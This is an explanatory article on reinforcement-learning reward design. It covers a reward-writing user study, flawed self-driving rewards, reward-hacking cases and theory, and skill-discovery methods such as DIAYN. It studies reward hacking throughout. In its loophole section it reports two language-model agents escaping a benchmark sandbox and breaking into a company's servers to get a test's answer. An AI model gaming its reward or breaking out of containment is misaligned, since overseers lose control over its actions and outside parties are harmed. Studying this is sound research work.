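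Participant 25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The participant's reward function therefore gave 1 for being neither, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. These numbers all look reasonable as ratings of the four states, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

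A typical successful trip shows why. If the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the four-by-four grid, an agent that reaches the food gets about ten meals before it becomes thirsty.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Eat and become thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
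| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |

Drinking for the same 29 steps earns a reward of 8.7, or about 4.9 if thirst can return on the same step the agent drinks. Both are more than the trip earns, and most trips go worse than this one because the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty. On the task metric, the trip scores 10 and drinking scores 0.

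Subtracting 0.3 from all four numbers, so that drinking earns nothing, wouldn't fix the reward, because every policy would lose the same 60 points per episode and the ranking wouldn't change. The ranking depends on the gaps between the grades, weighted by how long the agent spends in each state, and that is hard to judge by eye. Participant 23 warned that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet that participant's own reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], gave 0.5 for this state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

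In two later studies, participants had to judge rewards without training an agent and seeing the result. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards after seeing how a domain expert ranked 12 trajectories. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how closely each reward's ranking of the trajectories matched the expert's, they were right 93% of the time. The researchers had deliberately picked rewards that graded states one at a time or differed in scale, so accuracy on ordinary pairs would probably be higher than 65%.

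In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, another 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. Five worked without an alignment score and adjusted the weights about 50 times each. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time, compared with 63% for the six people who saw the score and 100% for the game's default reward. The 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which would result if agents trained on one person's reward always landed on the pad and those trained on the other four never did.

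The four studies discussed here looked at small groups working on toy problems, and they share several authors, so they don't give an exact failure rate for the profession. They do suggest that trial and error is so common because people who know the field well can't reliably predict what an agent will learn from a reward, even when the reward has only four numbers.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

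Published rewards have had more time and more reviewers than a reward a volunteer writes in an hour. Knox and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of the papers in detail and wrote to the authors for missing information. They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward is flawed, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

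| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, 2 more arguably |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
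| Loopholes | Trained agents keep doing something unwanted that earns reward | One example, a racing car that stays in the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome people care about, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to make agents perform better | All 8 whose authors described their process |
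| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, ending rules or step length | 9 of 10 |

Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed a safe form such as potential-based shaping. The shaping terms included bonuses for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. Each of these rules of thumb is wrong in some situations. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

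For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. One of the rewards, published with the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 if the car is entirely in the opposite lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and then swerves into the opposite lane and crashes at the halfway point gets

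500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501

The parked car gets 0 points and a completed drive gets 1,003, so an agent that can finish safely will still prefer to finish. But an agent that is certain to crash will also set off, because crashing halfway scores 501 points more than staying parked. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison ranked the crash above staying parked.

The other two ranked the drives correctly, so the next question is how much risk they accept. Suppose the car completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

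G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return, and solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

One of the two rewards is for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second limit runs out returns −1. So

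p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

Under this reward, driving scores higher than waiting as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one in six attempts. For a 20 m crossing, that is one collision every 0.11 km. Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car would still score higher by driving than by waiting even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do in the United States.

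The returns depend on guesses about speeds and route lengths, though moderate changes to them wouldn't eliminate such a large gap. A fairer objection is that nobody intended these agents to drive on real roads. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, and crashes in a simulator harm no one. Designers also have a practical reason to keep penalties small. Limiting the acceptable crash rate to one per 100,000 successful crossings would require raising the intersection reward's collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000, and an unskilled agent facing that penalty would probably learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or raising the penalty to its true value as the driving improves, as designers of walking robots do with effort penalties.

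### Judging the agent by a separate metric

Many practitioners would reply that these errors matter little if they judge the finished agent by a separate task metric. On this view, the reward is only a training tool, and one that ranks outcomes absurdly is fine as long as the resulting agent drives well.

Both teams accept part of this. Booth and colleagues advise defining two rewards, one to specify the problem and one that the designer can tune as a setting of the learner. Knox and colleagues accept tuning such helper terms, and also accept revising the reward when an agent's behaviour changes the designer's mind about what the task is.

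But the participants in the Hungry Thirsty study had an exact, separate metric and knew the team would judge them by it, and more than half still submitted a reward that failed in the hardest layout. A metric reveals problems only in the situations where somebody measures it. The designer may also train the final agent for much longer than the trial versions, which gives it more time to find behaviour that the reward favours by mistake.

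Most of the driving papers that used shaping reported other metrics, such as collisions, instead of the return. Readers can see how often the car crashed but not why. More training should help if the algorithm hasn't yet learned to maximise the reward, but it may make crashes more frequent if the reward favours risky driving.

For driving, a good metric is also hard to find. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel between disengagements, when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over, but a nervous safety driver lowers that number while preventing collisions. The average share of the route completed doesn't distinguish a car that always stops halfway from one that finishes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off.

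## What do agents do when the reward misses the intention?

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with that score as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared, which earned more than completing the course. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

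Agents can learn behaviour that scores well on the written reward but badly on the designer's intention, which is called reward hacking. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. At one stage the reward for grasping measured the height of the brick's underside, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Turning a 2 cm tall brick upside down raises its underside by 2 cm, so it would earn the same reward as lifting the brick 2 cm.

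HalfCheetah's reward has no term for posture, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) shows a cheetah that learned to travel on its back. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) describes another HalfCheetah agent that learned to cartwheel and did so much better than earlier agents that it broke the simulator.

### Falling over to save points

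Sometimes an agent gets the most reward by ending the episode early. An unskilled humanoid, for example, did better by falling than by running badly. Suppose a walking robot averages a reward of −0.2 per step. Walking for all 1,000 steps of an episode gives a total of −200, while falling at step 10 gives −2, so the algorithm learns to fall.

Without discounting, the designer could fix this with a penalty of more than 198 for falling, or with a bonus of more than 0.2 for every step. With a bonus of 0.3, walking returns 100 and falling returns 1. A constant bonus can reverse the ranking here because the agent's behaviour determines how long the episode lasts. In Hungry Thirsty, every episode lasted 200 steps, so adding the same number to every step's reward did not change the ranking.

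The per-step bonus causes the opposite problem in tasks that end with success, because the agent can earn more by delaying. Say a robot gets 10 points for reaching a door, which ends the episode, and 0.1 for each step before that. Going straight there in 50 steps earns 15 points, while wandering for 1,000 steps without reaching the door earns 100.

### Wrong weights, wrong quantity, wrong scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt divided reward errors into three kinds. An example of each comes from one of their test environments, a traffic simulator in which the agent drives a few autonomous cars among many human drivers.

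| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The reward contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions | Too small a penalty for changing lanes |
| Wrong quantity | The reward uses a poor stand-in for the goal | Average speed instead of commute time |
| Wrong scope | The reward measures over too small an area or too short a time | Speed measured only near a merge |

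If a designer badly sets the effort weight that decides whether a robot runs, walks or stands still, that is an error of the first kind. The flipped brick is an example of the second.

In the other three environments, the agent set the level of lockdown in a simulated pandemic, gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment, the team wrote a "true" reward to represent what people want and one or more flawed versions, with nine flawed versions in all. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true one. They also varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training time, the precision of the actions and the amount of noise in the observations.

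With five of the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In four of those five cases, the true reward fell abruptly once the agents passed some level of capability. The team designed the flaws on purpose, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

The traffic simulator shows how such a drop can happen. An agent that maximises average speed can park its cars on an on-ramp, so that nobody merges and the highway traffic flows freely. For example, if 90 cars are on the highway at 20 metres per second and 10 are on the ramp at 10, the average is 19. If blocking the ramp stops those 10 cars and lets the other 90 speed up to 25, the average rises to 22.5, but the 10 drivers are stuck on the ramp. An agent that isn't capable enough to discover this may merge normally and look safe. Merging doesn't gradually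 turn into blocking the ramp, so there may be few warning signs before a more capable agent blocks it.

### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer can be sure that this won't happen. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the written one. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

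J₁(π) < J₁(π′)  and  J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The written reward and the intended reward are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another increases the written return while making the intended outcome worse.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A written reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A written reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but none of the eight possible combinations of rooms has both a higher written score and a lower value to the owner than another.

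This safety disappears if the robot can also choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, is worth 0.5 both under the written reward and to the owner. Always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 under the written reward and 1 to the owner. The written reward therefore ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves, as its main theorem, that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem applies to any set that contains some policy along with all small variations of it. It holds because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Suppose the owner values a minute of cleaning in the kitchen and in the bedroom at 1 point each, but the written reward gives 2 for the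 kitchen and 1 for the bedroom. Ten more minutes in the kitchen and 15 fewer in the bedroom raise the written return by 20 − 15 = 5 points and lower the owner's by 15 − 10 = 5. Some trade like this exists whenever two rewards differ in a way that affects the ranking, and if the policies can vary freely, at least one of them will produce it. Potential-based shaping is safe because it doesn't affect the ranking.

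Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the written reward doesn't help, because that set also includes small variations. For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward has another that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither equivalent to it nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition the original theorem left out, excluding lists where the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line. It also proves that even with a perfect reward, an imperfect simulator will almost always rank some pair of policies the wrong way round if the set of policies is large enough.

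The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, which a real robot doesn't have, and they count every reversal, however small or hard to find. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would be enough to make a dishwashing reward hackable, although Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a policy. The theorems therefore show that almost any imperfect reward could go wrong, but not how likely that is.

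### Why a flawed reward helps at first

In many cases the true return rises for a while before it falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

A simplified cleaning robot has ten minutes of battery. Its owner values a minute of vacuuming at 1 and a minute of dusting at 2, but the designer swapped these weights in the reward function. At first the robot vacuums for two minutes, dusts for two and stands idle for the rest. Training then adds two minutes of vacuuming for each extra minute of dusting, because that direction raises the return under the swapped weights fastest.

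| Stage of training | Vacuuming | Dusting | Written return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 min | 2 min | 6 | 6 |
| Battery fully used | 6 min | 4 min | 16 | 14 |
| End | 10 min | 0 min | 20 | 10 |

While the robot has idle time, it can do more vacuuming and dusting, which raises both the written return and the true return. Once the battery limits how much it can do, it can raise the written return only by replacing dusting with vacuuming, which lowers the true return.

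In general, the visit frequencies that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, whose number of dimensions depends on the problem. Each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the visit frequencies roughly in the direction of the written reward until they reach a face, then along that face. If the angle between the written and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises until the path reaches the first face. The path turns at each new face, and after a turn the true return may start to fall.

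Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds and other artificial environments, using pairs of randomly generated rewards that ranged from similar to nearly unrelated. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell. The geometry also explains why this pattern is less likely when the two rewards are similar. People don't write rewards at random, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often handwritten rewards produce it.

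They also derived a rule for when to stop training. The designer estimates the largest plausible angle θ between the two rewards and stops when

(gain in written return) / (change in visit frequencies) < sin θ × (length of the written reward, as a vector)

For the cleaning robot, θ is about 37 degrees, so sin θ is 0.6. The written reward is the vector (2, 1), which has a length of about 2.24. Multiplying that length by sin θ gives a threshold of 1.34. The first stretch of training gains 2.24 per unit of change, which is above the threshold, but the second gains only 0.71, so the rule stops training when the battery runs out. The true return at that point is 14.

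In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. The loss is this large because the rule must prevent a drop for every possible true reward within the angle, and most of them would have kept improving. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may not help at all.

### Rewards that work for ordinary behaviour

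In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted a less strict definition of reward hacking. They argue that designers imagine an ordinary range of behaviour and choose a reward that tracks the goal within it. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow among human drivers because they rarely park on on-ramps.

One definition of reward hacking starts with a base policy, such as a model of human driving. A written reward counts as a *proxy* if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy. This definition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward multiplied by −1, and it doesn't count a mediocre result as hacking if the result is at least as good as the base policy's.

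Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a different threshold, which is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this threshold, but a broken vase is not a catastrophe, so they also measure how far below it an outcome falls. Their second reference point is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The closer an outcome comes to that value, the more catastrophic it is.

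The correlation definition leads to a guarantee. Measure a policy's gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Here χ² measures how unusual the new policy's behaviour is compared with the base policy's. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is how many times as often the new policy visits it as the base policy does. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's visits, minus 1. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a χ² of 4 guarantee a true gain of at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 0.375. A proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 16 give a bound of −0.5, so the true return may have fallen. The agent should therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty for unusual behaviour.

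Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties in Pan's traffic, pandemic and glucose environments and in a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid world, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes appear watered from there. The table shows the median true return over five training runs; higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
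|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unusual actions (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unusual states and actions (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone gave far worse results than the base policy in all four environments. Penalizing only unusual actions did almost nothing for the glucose patient, because giving slightly less insulin at each step looks normal while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty on states and actions worked better, but in the pandemic environment it achieved only about 11% of the improvement from training on the true reward. These results also use the penalty strength that gave the best true return, which a designer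 couldn't identify without measuring the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward with correlation r to the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If the true reward is one of these, their theorem gives a lower limit on how well the policy does relative to the base policy. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and competitive true returns. They chose r by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case return, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. A second version assumes that the designer knows which features belong in the reward but not their weights. It lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a feature that the designer had left out.

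Both guarantees apply only if the new policy stays within the states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits, because the correlation was measured only there and may not hold elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method's policies sometimes left this region because the network that estimates how unusual a state is had not trained for long enough. The guarantees are less useful for a robot that can't walk yet than for a driving agent that can start from human driving, because the robot has to reach states that its current policy never visits.

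### Fixing loopholes one at a time

Many engineers would call these failures bugs, and a simple repair often works. Measuring the brick's height from a better reference point removes the reason to flip it, and subtracting reward when the bicycle moves away from the goal stops it from circling. Adding the bedroom to the cleaning robot's reward made that reward unhackable for the eight original choices. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a systematic repair procedure and a proof that, under the paper's assumptions, the policy that maximises the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy.

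Somebody has to notice a faulty reward before it can be fixed, and the agent may find a way around the fix. In the video game Road Runner, agents tend to get themselves killed near the end of the first level so that they can replay it for more points. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a second network on human examples to block such moves. The agent learned to exploit the network's mistakes in the top right corner of the screen, where it could still get killed. Language-model agents have found loopholes that are harder to anticipate. In July 2026, two OpenAI models taking a hacking benchmark escaped their sandbox and broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face to get the solution to one of the benchmark's tests.

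The abrupt drops reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* are a stronger reason to doubt patching. A designer could fix every fault that the current agent reveals, then train a larger network on the same reward and find a new fault. Patching is reasonable when failures do little harm and somebody watches the agent, as in most simulated robot work, but the designer needs to test again after every change to the network, the algorithm or the training time.

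### Bad reward or weak optimiser?

Strange behaviour can come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward. The algorithm may have settled on a local optimum, a mediocre policy that no small change improves. To find the cause, the designer can use a demonstration, a scripted controller or another trained policy to produce the intended behaviour, then compare its return under the written reward with the agent's. If the strange behaviour scores higher, the reward is wrong and a better algorithm won't help. If the intended behaviour scores higher, the algorithm failed to find it.

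The boat scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course, so the reward was at fault. The cheetah probably ended up on its back because the optimiser failed to find a higher-scoring run. Sliding at 1 metre per second with a control cost of 0.2 would return 800 over an episode, compared with 2,782 for the earlier example of a cheetah running at 3 metres per second. *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes the arm-flailing run of a well-known simulated humanoid as a probable local optimum.

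The comparison has to use the return that the algorithm maximises. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that arrives after 500 steps is worth about 0.66 at the start, less than an immediate reward of 1. If the intended behaviour earns the higher return only without discounting, the designer should change the discount factor before rewriting the reward. Errors in the simulator can also be the cause. A gait that earns a high return only because of an error in the simulated physics should lose its advantage in a second simulator or on a real robot.

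When nobody can supply an example of the intended behaviour, the designer can train for longer, or with a larger network, and track both the return from the written reward and the task metric. If both rise, the optimiser was probably limiting the agent's performance. If the return rises while the metric falls, the reward is wrong. The check has to continue throughout training, because both numbers can rise for a long time under a flawed reward, as they did for the cleaning robot until the battery ran out.

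## How can an agent learn distinct skills with no task reward?

A designer who can't write a good reward for one behaviour can let the agent learn many and choose among them afterwards, an approach called skill discovery. The agent still needs a reward at each step, usually a measure of how easily an observer could tell from the agent's state which skill it is using. For example, a simulated cheetah gets a high reward if it runs forward under skill 1 and backward under skill 2, but a low reward if it trembles on the spot under both.

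### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable Z takes each value z with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

With four equally likely skills and natural logarithms, the entropy is log 4 = 1.39. If the agent always used the same skill, the skill would be certain and the entropy would be 0. If it used one skill 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the entropy would be 0.94. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of skills, which is 4, 1 and about 2.6 in these three cases.

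Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For skills Z and states S,

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

where H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty about the skill that remains after an observer sees the state. Suppose the four equally likely skills are running forward, running backward, standing still and also standing still. An observer who sees the cheetah running knows the skill. An observer who sees it standing has two candidates left, an uncertainty of log 2 = 0.69. The cheetah stands half the time, so H(Z|S) is 0.35 and the mutual information is 1.39 − 0.35 = 1.04. If the fourth skill were a flip, it would rise to 1.39, and if all four skills stood still, it would fall to 0.

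Calculating in the other direction, as H(S) − H(S|Z), gives the same answer. The cheetah runs forward a quarter of the time, runs backward a quarter of the time and stands for the other half, so H(S) is 1.04. Knowing the skill removes all of that uncertainty, so H(S|Z) is 0.

### Empowerment

The idea of using such a quantity in place of a task reward is older than deep reinforcement learning. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, objected that designers had to write and tweak a new utility function for every system and task. They proposed a single function for all of them, called empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent could have on what it later senses. Formally, n-step empowerment is

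E = max I(A_t, …, A_{t+n−1} ; S_{t+n})

where the A's are the agent's next n actions, S_{t+n} is its sensor reading after them, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. If a hundred different actions all lead to the same reading, empowerment is zero.

On an open grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. Klyubin and colleagues used base-2 logarithms, so five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby blocks some routes and lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits, or about 58 cells. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can produce about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore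 approach a movable box and avoid a fixed one, even though the formula has no term for boxes.

The result depends on the sensor. If it doesn't report the movable box's position, the box has no effect on empowerment. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin and colleagues, gives the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. The two actions have the same result for someone who only looks at the page, but different results for someone who also feels which hand moved.

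In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they used empowerment to control a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The usual task is to keep the pole upright, but this controller's only goal was empowerment. As in the grid, they calculated empowerment as if the agent chose its whole sequence of actions in advance and carried it out without observing anything along the way.

### Variational Intrinsic Control

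Empowerment scores each state by what the agent could do from there, but it doesn't give the agent a set of behaviours to use. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) trained those behaviours directly. They called them options, meaning policies that also decide when to stop, and maximised the mutual information between the option and the state in which it ends.

An option reacts to the state at every step, which matters a lot when the environment is noisy. In a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms and random pushes, an agent using options could reliably reach the equivalent of about 46 different states, compared with fewer than 5 when it used sequences of actions fixed in advance.

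To compute the mutual information exactly, the algorithm would need to know how likely each option is, given the final state. Gregor and colleagues trained a function q to estimate this. The agent picks an option Ω with probability p(Ω), follows it to a final state s_f and receives the reward

r = log q(Ω | s_0, s_f) − log p(Ω | s_0)

where s_0 is the starting state. The algorithm then trains q to name the option that the agent actually used. In a small noisy grid with 30 equally likely options, the options learned to go to different places, so that q could recognise them.

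The method was hard to use beyond such examples. When Gregor and colleagues replaced simple linear functions with neural networks, training failed until they held the reward fixed while the policy learned and then the policy fixed while q learned. The agent also had little reason to explore. When it reaches a new state, q has not been trained on that state and probably predicts the wrong option, so the agent gets a low reward. With 30 options, if q gives the right one a probability of 1%, the reward is −4.6 + 3.4 = −1.2. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of several such methods, describes the same penalty on unseen states.

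Gregor and colleagues responded with a second algorithm, which treats individual actions as the choices to infer. In this version, even random actions give q useful examples to learn from. In the four-room grid without noise, the agent learned to pass through the narrow doors and reach the equivalent of about 400 end points.

### DIAYN, step by step

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, made the idea work on simulated robots. Their method, DIAYN, uses a single policy network for all the skills. The network receives the state and an extra input z that selects the skill. With four skills, z is (0, 0, 1, 0) for skill 3. HalfCheetah's state has 17 numbers, so its policy receives 17 + 4 = 21 numbers. Holding z fixed for a whole episode gives one skill.

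The objective has three parts:

F = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S)

I(S;Z) is large when the skill determines which states the agent visits. Subtracting I(A;Z|S) removes credit for skills that differ only in their actions. For example, an observer can't see how hard a robot arm grips a cup if the cup doesn't move, so grip strength shouldn't count as a difference between skills. H(A|S) is largest when the actions of all the skills, taken together, are as random as possible.

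The last two parts simplify. I(A;Z|S) equals H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z), so H(A|S) cancels and leaves

F = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

The designer maximises H(Z) by keeping all skills equally likely. H(A|S,Z) is the randomness of each skill's own actions. Eysenbach and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that already maximises this randomness along with the reward, and gave the randomness a weight of 0.1. Maximising it pushes the skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly will sometimes drift, and an observer will confuse it with another skill if the two operate in nearby states.

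That leaves H(Z|S), the uncertainty about the skill once the state is known. Calculating it requires the true probability p(z|s) of each skill in each state, which nobody has. DIAYN trains a network called the discriminator to estimate it, and its estimate is q(z|s). Replacing p with q can only lower the average:

E[ log p(z|s) ] ≥ E[ log q(z|s) ]

Suppose two skills visit some state equally often, so the true probability p of each is 50% and the average of log p is −0.69. If the discriminator wrongly assigns them probabilities q of 90% and 10%, the average of log q is half of −0.11 plus half of −2.30, or −1.20. Using q in place of p gives a variational lower bound, which means the discriminator's errors can make the skills appear less distinct on average than they are, but never more distinct. Training the discriminator brings the bound closer to the true value, and training the policy raises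 the bound.

The part of the bound that depends on the visited states becomes the intrinsic reward:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With four equally likely skills, log p(z) is −1.39, so the agent's reward is 1.39 plus the log of the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill.

| Probability given to the right skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.39 |
| 97% | 1.36 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
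| 25% (chance) | 0 |
| 10% | −0.92 |

The reward cannot exceed log 4 = 1.39. Once the discriminator assigns 97% probability to the correct skill, making the skill more distinctive can add at most 0.03 per step. *COLLIE* (2026) points out that maximising mutual information can therefore produce skills in which the agent hardly moves.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The algorithm picks a skill z at random and keeps it for the whole episode.
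2. At each step, the policy chooses an action from the state and z.
3. The discriminator receives the state and gives a probability for each skill, from which the algorithm computes the reward.
4. Soft actor-critic updates the policy to increase the reward.
5. The discriminator learns to predict z from the visited states.

Nobody has to label the states for the discriminator, because the algorithm chose z itself and knows the right answer.

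At the start, all four skills look much the same and the discriminator does little better than chance. But the network's random initial weights might make the cheetah lean forward slightly more often under skill 2. The discriminator learns to give skill 2 a probability of, say, 30% when the cheetah leans forward. Leaning forward under skill 2 then gives a reward of log(0.30/0.25) = 0.18, so the cheetah learns to do it more. Under the other skills, it gives a reward of about −0.07, so the cheetah learns to avoid it. As the difference grows, the discriminator becomes more certain and the reward increases further.

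The policy and the discriminator help each other improve, which makes training more stable than in methods where two networks compete. Eysenbach and colleagues report that changing the random seed did not noticeably change the skills.

The skills can overlap at first and differ only later. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway that led to a large room. It received almost no reward in the hallway, where all the skills overlapped, but it learned to go through because it could get more reward in the room.

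### Why the reward subtracts log p(z)

When all skills are equally likely, log p(z) is the same number at every step. Including it still matters when the agent can end the episode, as in the case of the walking robot that fell over to avoid losing points.

Without the subtraction, the reward would be log q(z|s), which is negative unless the discriminator assigns the skill a probability of 1. If the discriminator assigned a probability of 60% to a Hopper's skill, the reward for each step would be −0.51. Hopping for 1,000 steps would return −511, and falling over after 20 would return −10, so the agent would learn to fall. Subtracting log p(z) adds 1.39 to the reward for each step, so hopping returns about 876 and falling about 18.

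The agent now earns zero reward when the discriminator does no better than chance, so ending an episode is worth the same as continuing without being recognisable. If the discriminator recognises a skill better than chance, the agent has a reason to stay alive. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the term can be dropped in tasks where finishing quickly is desirable, such as driving a car up a hill.

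### What DIAYN learned

On HalfCheetah, DIAYN learned to run forward and backward at various speeds, do flips and fall over. On Hopper, it learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. On Ant, it learned to jump, turn on the spot, flip onto its back and walk along many curves, but it did not learn to walk in a straight line.

This reward doesn't penalise falling over. A cheetah lying on its nose is in states that a running cheetah doesn't visit, so the discriminator can easily recognise it. Similarly, the ant's paths can be curved because a curve is as easy to recognise as a straight line, and the reward doesn't favour either.

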